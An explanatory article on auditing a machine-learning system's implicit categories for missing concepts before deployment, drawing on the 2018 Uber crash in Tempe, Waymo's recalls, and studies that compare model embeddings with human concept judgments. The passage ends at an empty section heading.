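# How to audit an AI system's implicit categories for missing concepts before deployment

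## What a model's implicit categories are and how one can be missing

A machine-learning system that sorts inputs, flags them or answers questions treats some inputs alike and others differently, so it works with categories. Its developers write down a few of these categories, but most are implicit. They form during training, when an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings until its outputs fit many examples, and no document lists them. Auditing the implicit categories means finding out, before deployment, which distinctions the system draws and which it needs but lacks. The practice has no settled name or procedure. It borrows from accident investigation, cognitive science, software testing, statistics and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks).

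### Written labels and learned categories

Suppose a hospital receives several thousand messages a day from patients and installs a system that sorts each one into one of four groups: appointments, prescriptions, billing and clinical questions. Staff chose the four names and labelled old messages by hand, and a neural network learned to reproduce their labels. Real clinics also have to sort messages. Medical assistants or care coordinators typically read patients' messages first and pass them to a physician, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, and practices in poorer areas are often short of such staff. *Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* proposes automating scheduling, refills and insurance checks while sending reports of sudden vision changes to clinicians.

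The four names in the label set determine what the network can output, but not which distinctions it learns to draw. To get from a message to a label, the network computes many numbers, called activations, and any distinction it has learned shows up as a difference between those numbers. It may separate messages that name a drug from those that do not, or polite messages from angry ones, if doing so helped to predict the staff's labels. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

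In a well-known case recounted in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chris Olah and colleagues examined an image recognition network trained only to name the subject of a photograph. The network had formed internal categories that no one had specified: windows, wheels and car bodies for recognising cars, and fur for recognising animals.

A concept here means a property or kind that an input may or may not have, such as "pedestrian", "sarcasm" or "reports a side effect". A model's learned ontology is the set of categories, and relations between them, that the model in effect uses, whether or not anyone specified them. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. The sense used here is closer to the one in information science, where an ontology is a written scheme of concepts and their relations, except that nobody wrote the learned one.

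Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, uses a stricter definition from cognitive science, in which a concept is a mental representation that stays stable across encounters and individuals, and argues that what researchers recover from language models falls far short of this. Barez and colleagues require only a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural description in human words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe human and machine concepts as overlapping sets, each with some concepts the other lacks. Their example of a machine concept is the idea behind the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and people have yet to understand the general idea behind it. Auditors looking for missing concepts are mostly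 looking for ones that people have and the machine may lack.

### Four kinds of category gap

A category gap is a distinction that the task requires but the system either does not make or does not act on. It helps to sort gaps into four kinds, though this is a working division and not an established taxonomy. A single failure can fit more than one kind.

Suppose a woman writes to the hospital that her father died last week and will not need Thursday's visit. Notices of death are an absent category here, because none of the four labels fits them and nothing inside the network sets them apart. The message goes to appointments because it mentions a visit, and an automatic reply offers her father a new date. The consequences of an absent category can be much worse. The automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 ran software that made no provision for people crossing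 outside a crosswalk.

A merged category covers things that need different treatment. "Should I take the tablets with food?" and "I have had chest pain since this morning" are both clinical questions, and if the network treats them alike, both wait in a queue that a nurse reads within two working days. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) documented this problem in models that read scans. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones, so a model can do well on average while doing badly on one subset. The paper reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Breaking results down by the patient data on file is only a partial remedy, because clinically important failures do not always match the categories in that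 data (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

A boundary is misplaced when the model has both categories but draws the line between them in the wrong place. Suppose a patient writes that new tablets have given her a rash. Nearly everyone who named a drug in the old messages wanted a refill, so the network learned to treat a drug name as a sign of a prescription request, and it sends her message to the pharmacy desk. Gaps of this kind are easy to miss when a category has a familiar name. OpenAI researchers once found a single activation that tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that people are less likely to look for because of the label.

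Finally, a category can be idle, meaning that the system draws the distinction but nothing it does depends on it. The hospital's network might mark urgent messages correctly while the queue software still orders them by arrival time. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which tested a general-purpose language model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms, found a failure that looks similar from outside. In urgent cases with recognised warning signs, the model repeatedly failed to turn the pattern of symptoms into suitably urgent advice, and fluent, plausible wording could easily hide this. It did not send everyone to the emergency room. The audit examined only the model's advice, not its internals, so it cannot settle whether the model failed to distinguish these cases or distinguished them but gave the same advice, and these two faults would need different repairs.

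Absent and merged categories have a precedent in the study of modelling languages, the notations in which engineers draw diagrams of a system. Analysts lay the notation beside a reference ontology and look for departures from a one-to-one match. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, list four departures:

- deficit, where a concept has no symbol;
- overload, where one symbol stands for several concepts;
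- redundancy, where several symbols stand for one concept;
- excess, where a symbol stands for no concept.

The method has been applied to attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps. The notation had no symbol for a vulnerability, a stakeholder or an asset (deficit), and its nodes could stand for goals, events, situations or objects (overload). In a model, deficit corresponds to an absent category and overload to a merged one. Misplaced boundaries and idle categories have no counterpart on the method's list of defects, presumably because a notation doesn't classify cases or act on them.

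### Gaps relative to a task and a list

A gap exists only where the model merges cases that its task treats differently. The hospital's network merges chest pain with questions about tablets, which would do no harm if the hospital used the system only to count messages per department. Someone therefore has to specify which distinctions the task requires. The reference list records them. It is an outside list or hierarchy of concepts, such as the triage nurses' protocol of warning symptoms, against which an examiner compares the model's categories. Builders of written ontologies similarly use competency questions to help decide what an ontology should cover and to check the result. *Discerning and Characterising Types of Competency Questions for Ontologies* (2024) collects 438 of these questions and notes that very limited guidance exists on how to write good ones.

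The gaps an audit finds depend on which list of categories it compares the model's against, and research on patient messages offers several. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) sorts messages by urgency (green, yellow or red), by the risk factors they mention, and by whether they carry enough information. *OPTIC* (2025), which reports on a triage model that outpatient providers were testing, describes an earlier classifier that used the categories straightforward, low, moderate and no decision. The invented hospital's four topics look nearly complete when compared with a list of topics such as scheduling, refills and insurance, but comparing them with the urgency scheme shows that they don't capture how urgent a message is.

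Shani asks "Whose concepts?" and warns that if designers fix boundaries too early, a model may fail to learn distinctions it otherwise would have. A list of concepts also has gaps. If neither the nurses' protocol nor the network has an entry for notices of death, comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

### Omissions, ordinary errors and unknown unknowns

When the network files a badly spelled question about an invoice under appointments, it makes an ordinary error. The billing category exists and the test set contains the right answer, so the mistake lowers the measured accuracy, and more training examples would probably help. When the network files a notice of death under appointments, the test counts the answer as correct, because whoever labelled the test messages had the same four labels to choose from and put such notices there too. Even if the hospital noticed and added a fifth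 label to the test set, the effect on accuracy would be small. If one message in two thousand reports a death, getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a Bosch paper on automated driving, explain the difference with planets. An astronomer who models two lumpy planets as points gets slightly wrong orbits, and better measurements of their mass reduce the error. If there is also a third planet that the astronomer doesn't know about, the two known planets will eventually move in a way that contradicts the predictions. Better measurements of those two won't fix this, so the astronomer has to rebuild the model to include the third. Gansch and Adee treat the first problem as one of accuracy and the second as one of correctness, though they concede that the line between them is blurred. Misplaced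 boundaries are close to that line, because a test set with enough rashes would expose the hospital's misplaced boundary.

*Unknown Unknowns*, a 2026 paper by the physicists Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, defines this problem formally. It calls a model P<sub>θ</sub> misspecified for a real process P* when P* ∉ {P<sub>θ</sub> : θ ∈ Θ}, that is, when no permitted setting θ of the model's parameters reproduces the process that generates the data. A better θ can fix an ordinary error, but no θ can give the hospital's network a fifth output. Because the definition counts the causal structure of the process as part of P*, a model can match every observation and still be misspecified, and no single diagnostic can confirm that it is not.

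The usual measures of uncertainty don't help much either, because a confidence interval covers only what the analyst put into the model. Fauriat (2026) writes in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that what lies outside a model's frame does not widen its error bars but "does not appear at all". Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the essay's prose.

The people examining a system can be more or less aware of a gap. A known unknown is a shortcoming that they know of or suspect but have not measured. For example, the hospital's staff may realise that hardly any of the old messages were in Spanish. An unknown unknown is a shortcoming that they do not know exists, as with the notices of death before the first complaint arrives. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues stress that a known unknown effectively becomes an unknown unknown when people measure it badly. If the hospital tests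 its system on two hundred Spanish messages that its own interpreters wrote, it may consider the problem solved while the network still fails on the Spanish that patients actually write.

Computer scientists often define the same terms relative to the model instead of the examiners. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of white dogs, which are unknown unknowns for an image classifier whose training data under-represented them, and notes that the classifier's confidence scores typically don't help reveal such errors. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes what it calls the open set assumption, that classes absent from training exist and can appear in use, where a model should ideally recognise them as unknown. A class that the examiners know about but the model confidently mistakes for another is an unknown unknown only relative to the model.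 In the rest of this discussion, "unknown" means unknown to the examiners.

### Whether a network has an ontology at all

Some researchers doubt that there is anything to audit, because a layered network has no obvious point where it stops sorting its input into categories and starts reasoning over them. The term "ontology" suggests that the network's output is F(x) = R(O(x)), where O is the part that sorts and R is the part that reasons. But one can split the network after any layer and call the earlier part O, which gives about as many ontologies as layers. One can also argue that the network keeps filtering its input right up to the output, and that no layer contains the categories.

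*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) supports this with an experiment. It compared small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so the complete behaviour of every neuron can be displayed as a picture. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search for images. Another learned to draw the same skull by the standard training method, which adjusts a network step by step towards a fixed target. The evolved network came close to having one component for each regularity in the picture. In the conventionally trained network, a single concept was split into disconnected pieces, each used in a different context, and these pieces interfered with pieces of other concepts. The experiment covers networks that draw one image, and Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that the result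 extends to large models.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Shani cites comparisons in which researchers repeated the training from a different random start, and only a fraction of the features found by sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting activations into nameable parts) recurred. Barez and colleagues add that calling an internal component a "borzoi detector" reflects a human choice, and that several descriptions can fit one behaviour equally well. An inventory of a large model's categories is therefore likely to look tidier than the model is.

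An audit can do without the inventory, however. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal component that carries the information, from its content, what the information is about, a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) urges on the field. The doubts above mostly concern vehicles. On those the specialists have not agreed either: by the account in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), they use the word "feature" for single neurons, for directions in the space of activations and for parts of circuits. To establish a category gap it is enough to find two inputs x and x′ that the task treats differently and the system treats the same:

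t(x) ≠ t(x′) while f(x) = f(x′)

Here t is the treatment the task requires and f is what the system does. All four kinds of gap produce such pairs, for example the rash and the refill request, or the notice of death and an ordinary cancellation. If the activations clearly differ between the two inputs but the system's action is the same, an idle category becomes the more likely explanation.

Jenelle Feather and colleagues showed in 2023 that one can test which distinctions a network makes without naming any concepts. Their method, which *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises, starts from a real image or sound and constructs a second input that produces matching activations at a chosen layer. From that layer onwards, the network can distinguish almost nothing between the two. People could still recognise images built from early layers to some extent,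 but those built from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them into sixteen classes at close to chance. The networks were treating inputs that no person would confuse as equivalent, although such synthetic inputs rarely arise in ordinary use.

Somebody has to choose x and x′ for each test, and nobody at the hospital will pair a notice of death with a cancellation unless it has occurred to them that the model might confuse the two. If Kumar and colleagues are right about large models, one successful pair also proves little, because the network may make a distinction in one context and not in another. For example, it might send a message about chest pain to a nurse when the patient mentions nothing else, but miss the same sentence at the end of a complaint about a bill.

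## Accident and recall reports that trace failures to categories

An accident is a test case that nobody had to think of beforehand. If investigators publish what a car's software computed in the seconds before a crash, outsiders can see which categories it had and what each of them led the car to do. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published such a record for the 2018 crash in Tempe. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since issued at least five recalls over failures that also seem to involve categories, though its recall reports contain much less detail.

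### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, the car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system recorded no sensor failure.

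The software first combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to put each detected object in one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", for unknown objects. It then predicted the object's path from the goal it attached to that class and the positions where the sensors had already detected the object. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane generally had the goal of continuing along that lane. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its plan or began to avoid a collision.

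The software assigned no goal to objects it classed as "other". It treated them as stationary and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Whenever an object changed class, the software stopped using that object's tracking history. If the classification kept changing, the software would treat a person walking steadily across the road as a succession of new objects, many of them stationary.

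This is what happened, in seconds before impact:

- 5.6: Radar detects the woman and the software classes her as a vehicle, not in the car's path.
- 5.2: Lidar detects her as "other". The software predicts that she will stay where she is.
- 4.2: The class changes to vehicle, without a history, and the prediction is again that she will not move.
- 3.9: The class is still vehicle, so the software now has a short history and predicts that she will travel along the lane to the left of the car.
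- 3.8 to 2.7: The class alternates several times between vehicle and "other", and the prediction alternates between standing still and travelling along the left lane.
- 2.6: The class changes to bicycle, standing still. A tenth of a second later it is a bicycle travelling along the left lane.
- 1.5: The class is "other" again, standing still but now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her.
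- 1.2: The class is bicycle, fully in the car's path. There is no longer room to steer around her, and the software suppresses braking for one second.
- 0.2: The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown.
- 0.02: The operator turns the wheel. The car hits the woman at 39 mph.

The software never classed her as a pedestrian and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had added the one-second suppression of braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software also would not brake at full strength if that could only soften a collision, not prevent it. Both rules made the last second worse, but most of the time available to respond had already passed.

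The car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted, 3.9 seconds before impact, that the pedestrian would walk into its lane. The car was then 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, 26 while the braking builds up and 16 at full strength.

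### The empty cell

A reviewer who had the design rules before the crash could have laid them out like this:

| Class | Goal attached | Predicted path | When the car responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a traffic lane | Travel with the traffic in that lane | From the goal and tracking history | If the predicted path crosses the car's |
| Bicyclist in a traffic lane | Travel with the traffic in that lane | From the goal and tracking history | If the predicted path crosses the car's |
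| Pedestrian near a crosswalk | An explicit goal, presumably to cross there | From the goal and tracking history | If the predicted path crosses the car's |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | (empty) | From observed velocity, if the class stays "pedestrian" | If the predicted path crosses the car's |
| Other | None, because the object is unknown | Standing still | Only if the object is directly in the car's path |

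The empty cell is the goal of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. "Other" has no goal either, but the designers had a reason for that, because software that can't identify an object can't predict where such objects usually go. That reason doesn't apply here, since the software does have a category for pedestrians, and people do cross roads between crosswalks.

Filling that cell might not have saved the woman, because the software never put her in the pedestrian row. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, attributes her misclassification to the absence of a crosswalk and states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report describes a somewhat narrower rule, under which the software gave such pedestrians no goal but could still predict a crossing from their movement, as long as it kept classing them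 as pedestrians.

If the narrower description is right, the loss of tracking history probably mattered more than the missing goal, and a table of classes and goals would not show that loss. The reviewer would have needed a second table listing what the software keeps for each possible change from one class to another. With four classes, that table would have had twelve entries, all showing that the software discards the object's history.

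Uber changed this rule after the crash, so that predictions use an object's earlier positions even when its class changes. It also removed the one-second suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision. At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and because the new version included other changes too, the result does not show which change made the difference.

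The category gap in Tempe came from rules that engineers designed. They decided which classes would have goals and what would happen to an object's history, and a reviewer could have read those decisions without examining a neural network. The switching between vehicle, bicycle and "other" may have come from a component trained on examples, but the investigators describe how the system combined sensor data, not how much of the classification was learned. Tempe is therefore good evidence that a category gap can contribute to a death, but it tells us little about categories that form during training, which have no list of goals to inspect.

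The gap was also only one contributor to the crash. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because she was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone. NTSB investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk as a contributing factor. They also found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from a system that could not correctly classify a pedestrian crossing between crosswalks or predict the pedestrian's path.

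### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

When a US manufacturer recalls a vehicle or its equipment, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, so the explanations in the Waymo reports are the company's own. In its filings on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, the "Description of the cause" field is blank, and readers have to look for causes in Waymo's descriptions of the defect, the events and the remedy. None of the three filings includes a timeline comparable to the one from Tempe.

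In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software is also designed to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move the car on.

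The cars had a category for school buses, but they had two responses to a school bus, waiting and getting out of the way, and gave precedence to the wrong one. Those features were not new, but the behaviour appeared only with an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Even thorough testing of the previous release would not have revealed it.

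Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. By then it had learned of twelve traffic citations and no collisions. The update may not have been enough. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA began examining the remedy in November 2026, and that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025.

The recall of May 2026 concerned flooded roads and covered 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to drive through, slowed down and kept going. This is close to an idle category, since the system drew the distinction but did not act on it enough. Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away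 from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The cars would therefore meet floodwater less often, but the remedy did not change how they responded to it. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

Construction zones on freeways are harder to interpret. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version that Waymo submitted on 2 July, covers 3,871 vehicles and lists thirteen entries into such zones:

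- one on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs into zones that had been planned in advance;
- seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

Waymo wrote that its safety committee also considered "other events", so thirteen may not be the full number.

Waymo attributed the defect to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. NHTSA's copy of the original filing, dated 17 June, has the same wording. These are different faults. If a car recognised the zone but drove in because it gave priority to avoiding another hazard, it had the category but the wrong priorities. If it failed to recognise the zone, it may have lacked the category, or it may have had an adequate one that these particular signs and cones did not trigger.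 Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the closure signs in the Phoenix entries, which points to a recognition fault, but it left both explanations open for the Bay Area entries.

The remedy does not show whether the cars failed to recognise construction zones or gave them too little priority, because Waymo addressed both. The new software recognised the zones better, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned zones in advance and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. All the cars capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

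### November 2026

The problem recurred in the autumn, and on 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Press reports differ on the number of vehicles recalled. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488, apparently for each recall, and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) gives more than 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* mentions a report of 3,871. The June filing has the same number, so this one was probably carried over by mistake.

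The accounts agree better on the events. Rivers, citing the recall documents, counts eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins notes that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The three cars on 9 November entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, much like those in the Bay Area in May. Any improvement the June update made in how the system handled coned lanes did not extend to all of them.

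Wilkins also quotes a phrase about "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The article attributes it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles but links to the federal recall report. If the phrase is from that report, Waymo blamed recognition more in November than in June. The system could still have the category and recognize instances of it poorly.

California's regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November, before the problem had been diagnosed, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. According to The Machine Record, the department also cited a car that tried to get past a highway patrol vehicle during a traffic break, in which an officer drives ahead of the traffic to hold it back. Rivers adds that the car briefly used the shoulder. A system might have no category for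 something as rare as a moving roadblock, but no published account establishes whether Waymo's system had one. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy.

The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily hid the officer from it. Waymo completed the software update for this on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The car evidently had a category for a person directing traffic, since it had been obeying one. More likely, it stopped applying the instruction when the officer disappeared from view, which would resemble the loss of tracking history in Tempe.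 In both cases, a list of the system's categories could look complete even though the system failed to retain what it had already observed.

### How far case reports can be trusted as evidence

Case reports can show that a gap mattered. In Tempe, investigators could trace the effects of particular rules from one tenth of a second to the next, which connected a missing goal to a death more directly than any benchmark score could have. Case reports are much weaker evidence that trained systems lack categories, and none of the six failures here establishes that a learned category was absent. The Tempe failure resulted from designed rules. In three of the Waymo recalls, the car recognised the school buses, floods or traffic officers involved. The two freeway recalls remain unresolved.

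Accident and recall reports also can't show how common gaps are. Waymo's June filing lists thirteen entries into construction zones but not how many zones the cars passed correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Cases reach the public record because someone was hurt, the police issued a citation or the company noticed, so a gap that has so far done no visible harm leaves no report. A good overall safety record doesn't rule such gaps out. Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, but even if that's true, they could still mishandle a rare kind of lane closure.

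It is harder to judge whether an audit would have found these gaps without hindsight. Uber's records from before the Tempe crash contained little warning. They listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two. It struck a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other, after the operator had taken over. The stretch of road where the woman died had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years.

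Other evidence also pointed to the missing concept. The median had four signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there, and brickwork that looked like a path. Arizona law already distinguished crossing at a crosswalk from crossing elsewhere. Most usefully, Uber's software drew the same distinction, so a reviewer would already have had the row in the table and would only have needed to ask what belonged in its empty cell. That makes Tempe an unusually favourable case for an audit. Even so, a reviewer in 2017 would have had many other combinations of road users, places and movements to consider, and would not have known which one would matter.

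## Comparing a model's categories with a human reference

Uber's engineers had written down the four classes their software used. An examiner of a trained network has to infer most of its categories from its answers or the numbers it computes, then compare them with a human list or human judgments.

### Matching label names

The simplest comparison uses only names. DataEval's *Ontology*, part of the documentation for a software library that checks computer-vision datasets, describes looking up each label among the preferred names, synonyms and identifiers in an outside ontology. A label is matched if it fits one concept, unmatched if it fits none, and ambiguous if it fits several. "Motorbike" matches if the ontology lists it as a synonym of "motorcycle". "Crane" would be ambiguous in an ontology that covers both birds and building machinery. An unmatched label may be a typing error, lie outside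 what the model is meant to recognise, or name a real concept that the ontology lacks.

Two labels can also correspond without meaning the same thing. Every sedan is a vehicle, so an examiner can safely replace "sedan" with "vehicle", but not the reverse. This difference helps the examiner find merged categories. If the nurses' protocol at the invented hospital lists chest pain, rashes and questions about dosage separately, the label "clinical questions" is broader than each of them, and renaming it won't recover the distinctions. The examiner also has to compare in both directions, first looking up each of the hospital's labels in the protocol to see whether it has a place there, then looking for protocol entries without a label to find what the label set lacks.

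Audits of commercial face-analysis services illustrate the difference between a wrong answer and a missing label. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru kept the services' two gender labels and compared error rates. The services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, a gap that better training could narrow. A year later, in *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker examined the labels, using photographs that people had tagged with their own gender. The services misclassified every non-binary person because their only possible outputs were "male" and "female". Google stopped applying gendered labels to people in its image-labelling service in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its software's inference of gender from faces. Both companies chose to remove gender labels instead of adding more,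 a remedy that an auditor looking only for missing labels might overlook.

Matching names shows nothing about how a system uses them. Uber's "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "bicyclist" would have matched almost any list of road users.

### Judgments of similarity and typicality

Psychologists study people's categories by asking for judgments, because those categories, like a model's, aren't written down. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three things and picks the one that belongs least. In a typicality test, people rate how well something fits a category, and they usually rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. Researchers have adapted both tests to language models, mostly by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or other inputs. They treat two things as similar if their embeddings are close.

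In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA3-70B, an open model trained only on text. They prompted it to supply the word for descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded its internal representation of the concept as it did so. For each set of three objects, they found the two with the most similar representations and counted the third as the model's odd one out. The model agreed with people's choices 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. It did much better at broad categories, with the same representations sorting objects into human-labelled categories such as animals and food with 90.6% accuracy.

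The model did worst in the odd-one-out test where people had relied on colour or texture. The people had seen pictures and the model had read only text, so missing information probably explains some of the disagreement. The result is still useful to an auditor because it suggests that a text-trained model's distinctions are likely to be coarse for colour and texture.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger comparison. The researchers digitised three psychology datasets from the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and took embeddings of the items from more than 40 language models. They sorted each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured agreement between the two groupings with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The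 models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

Agreement within categories was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, for example "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best also tended to match the typicality ratings least well, so an examiner's choice of layer affects which gaps appear.

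Despite these results, a chatbot may still give good typicality ratings when asked. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT's ratings were comparable to people's, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. A model can evidently contain information that distances between embeddings do not capture. The embedding studies also needed access to the models' internals, which excluded the closed frontier models, and the models they tested are now old.

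Pedrotti and colleagues studied narrower categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses, and gave eight open models the same task. They then ranked the answers by how readily people or models produced them. The best model's top five answers overlapped with people's by only 24%.

In a second test, Pedrotti and colleagues gave the models examples that people had given and had them choose the category. The models chose correctly 84% to 98% of the time among the 187 everyday categories, but only 38% to 64% of the time among 12 broad ones. They suggest that the everyday categories were easier partly because examples often contain the category's name, as "Christmas fir" does. Whether models agree with people about broad categories therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

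### Hierarchies built from embeddings

An examiner can also use embeddings to work out how a model groups its categories into larger ones. This is easiest with vision-language models, which learn to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The examiner can then name a group by finding the word whose embedding is closest to the group's. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues proposed this method in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2024). In their example, a model could group frogs, cats, dogs and horses by biology, with the mammals together, or by the usual background of their photographs. A model that grouped them by background might do well on ordinary photographs but fail when an animal appeared somewhere unusual.

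Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, applied a later version to 13 models:

1. They averaged the embeddings of each class's examples to get one point per class.
2. They joined the most similar points or groups under a new parent, and repeated this until they had a single tree.
3. They named each parent after the closest entry in WordNet, a large database of English words, without using any entry twice.
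4. They compared the tree with three general ontologies, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago.

For the comparison, they matched each parent in the tree to the most specific concept in the ontology that covered all the classes below it. If the ontology had a downward path of δ steps from a parent to its child, the link between them scored

min(1, 2/δ)

and if there was no such path it scored 0. A link from "animal" to "canine" that skips only "mammal" has two steps and scores 1. A link with four steps scores 0.5, and one from "canine" to "equine" scores 0. The score for the whole tree is the average over its links. The method can turn up strange groups. In a tree built from one model's image embeddings, birds and deer shared a parent named "avifaunal".

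Trees built from text embeddings matched the human ontologies slightly better than trees built from image embeddings. The difference averaged 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.032. Schwalbe and colleagues describe it as consistent, but it is too small to matter to someone choosing a model. Image embeddings were much better at classifying pictures, with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 52% for text embeddings.

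A more serious problem for an audit is that the trees may not describe the models well. Schwalbe and colleagues tested this by classifying pictures with the tree, starting at the top and moving to the closer child at each branch. With 10 classes, the tree method was on average 94% as accurate as the models' ordinary method, which picks the closest class directly. The figure fell to 55% with 100 classes and 26% with 1,000. An odd branch in a large tree may therefore be a quirk of the clustering that has little effect on what the model does.

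### Abstraction alignment

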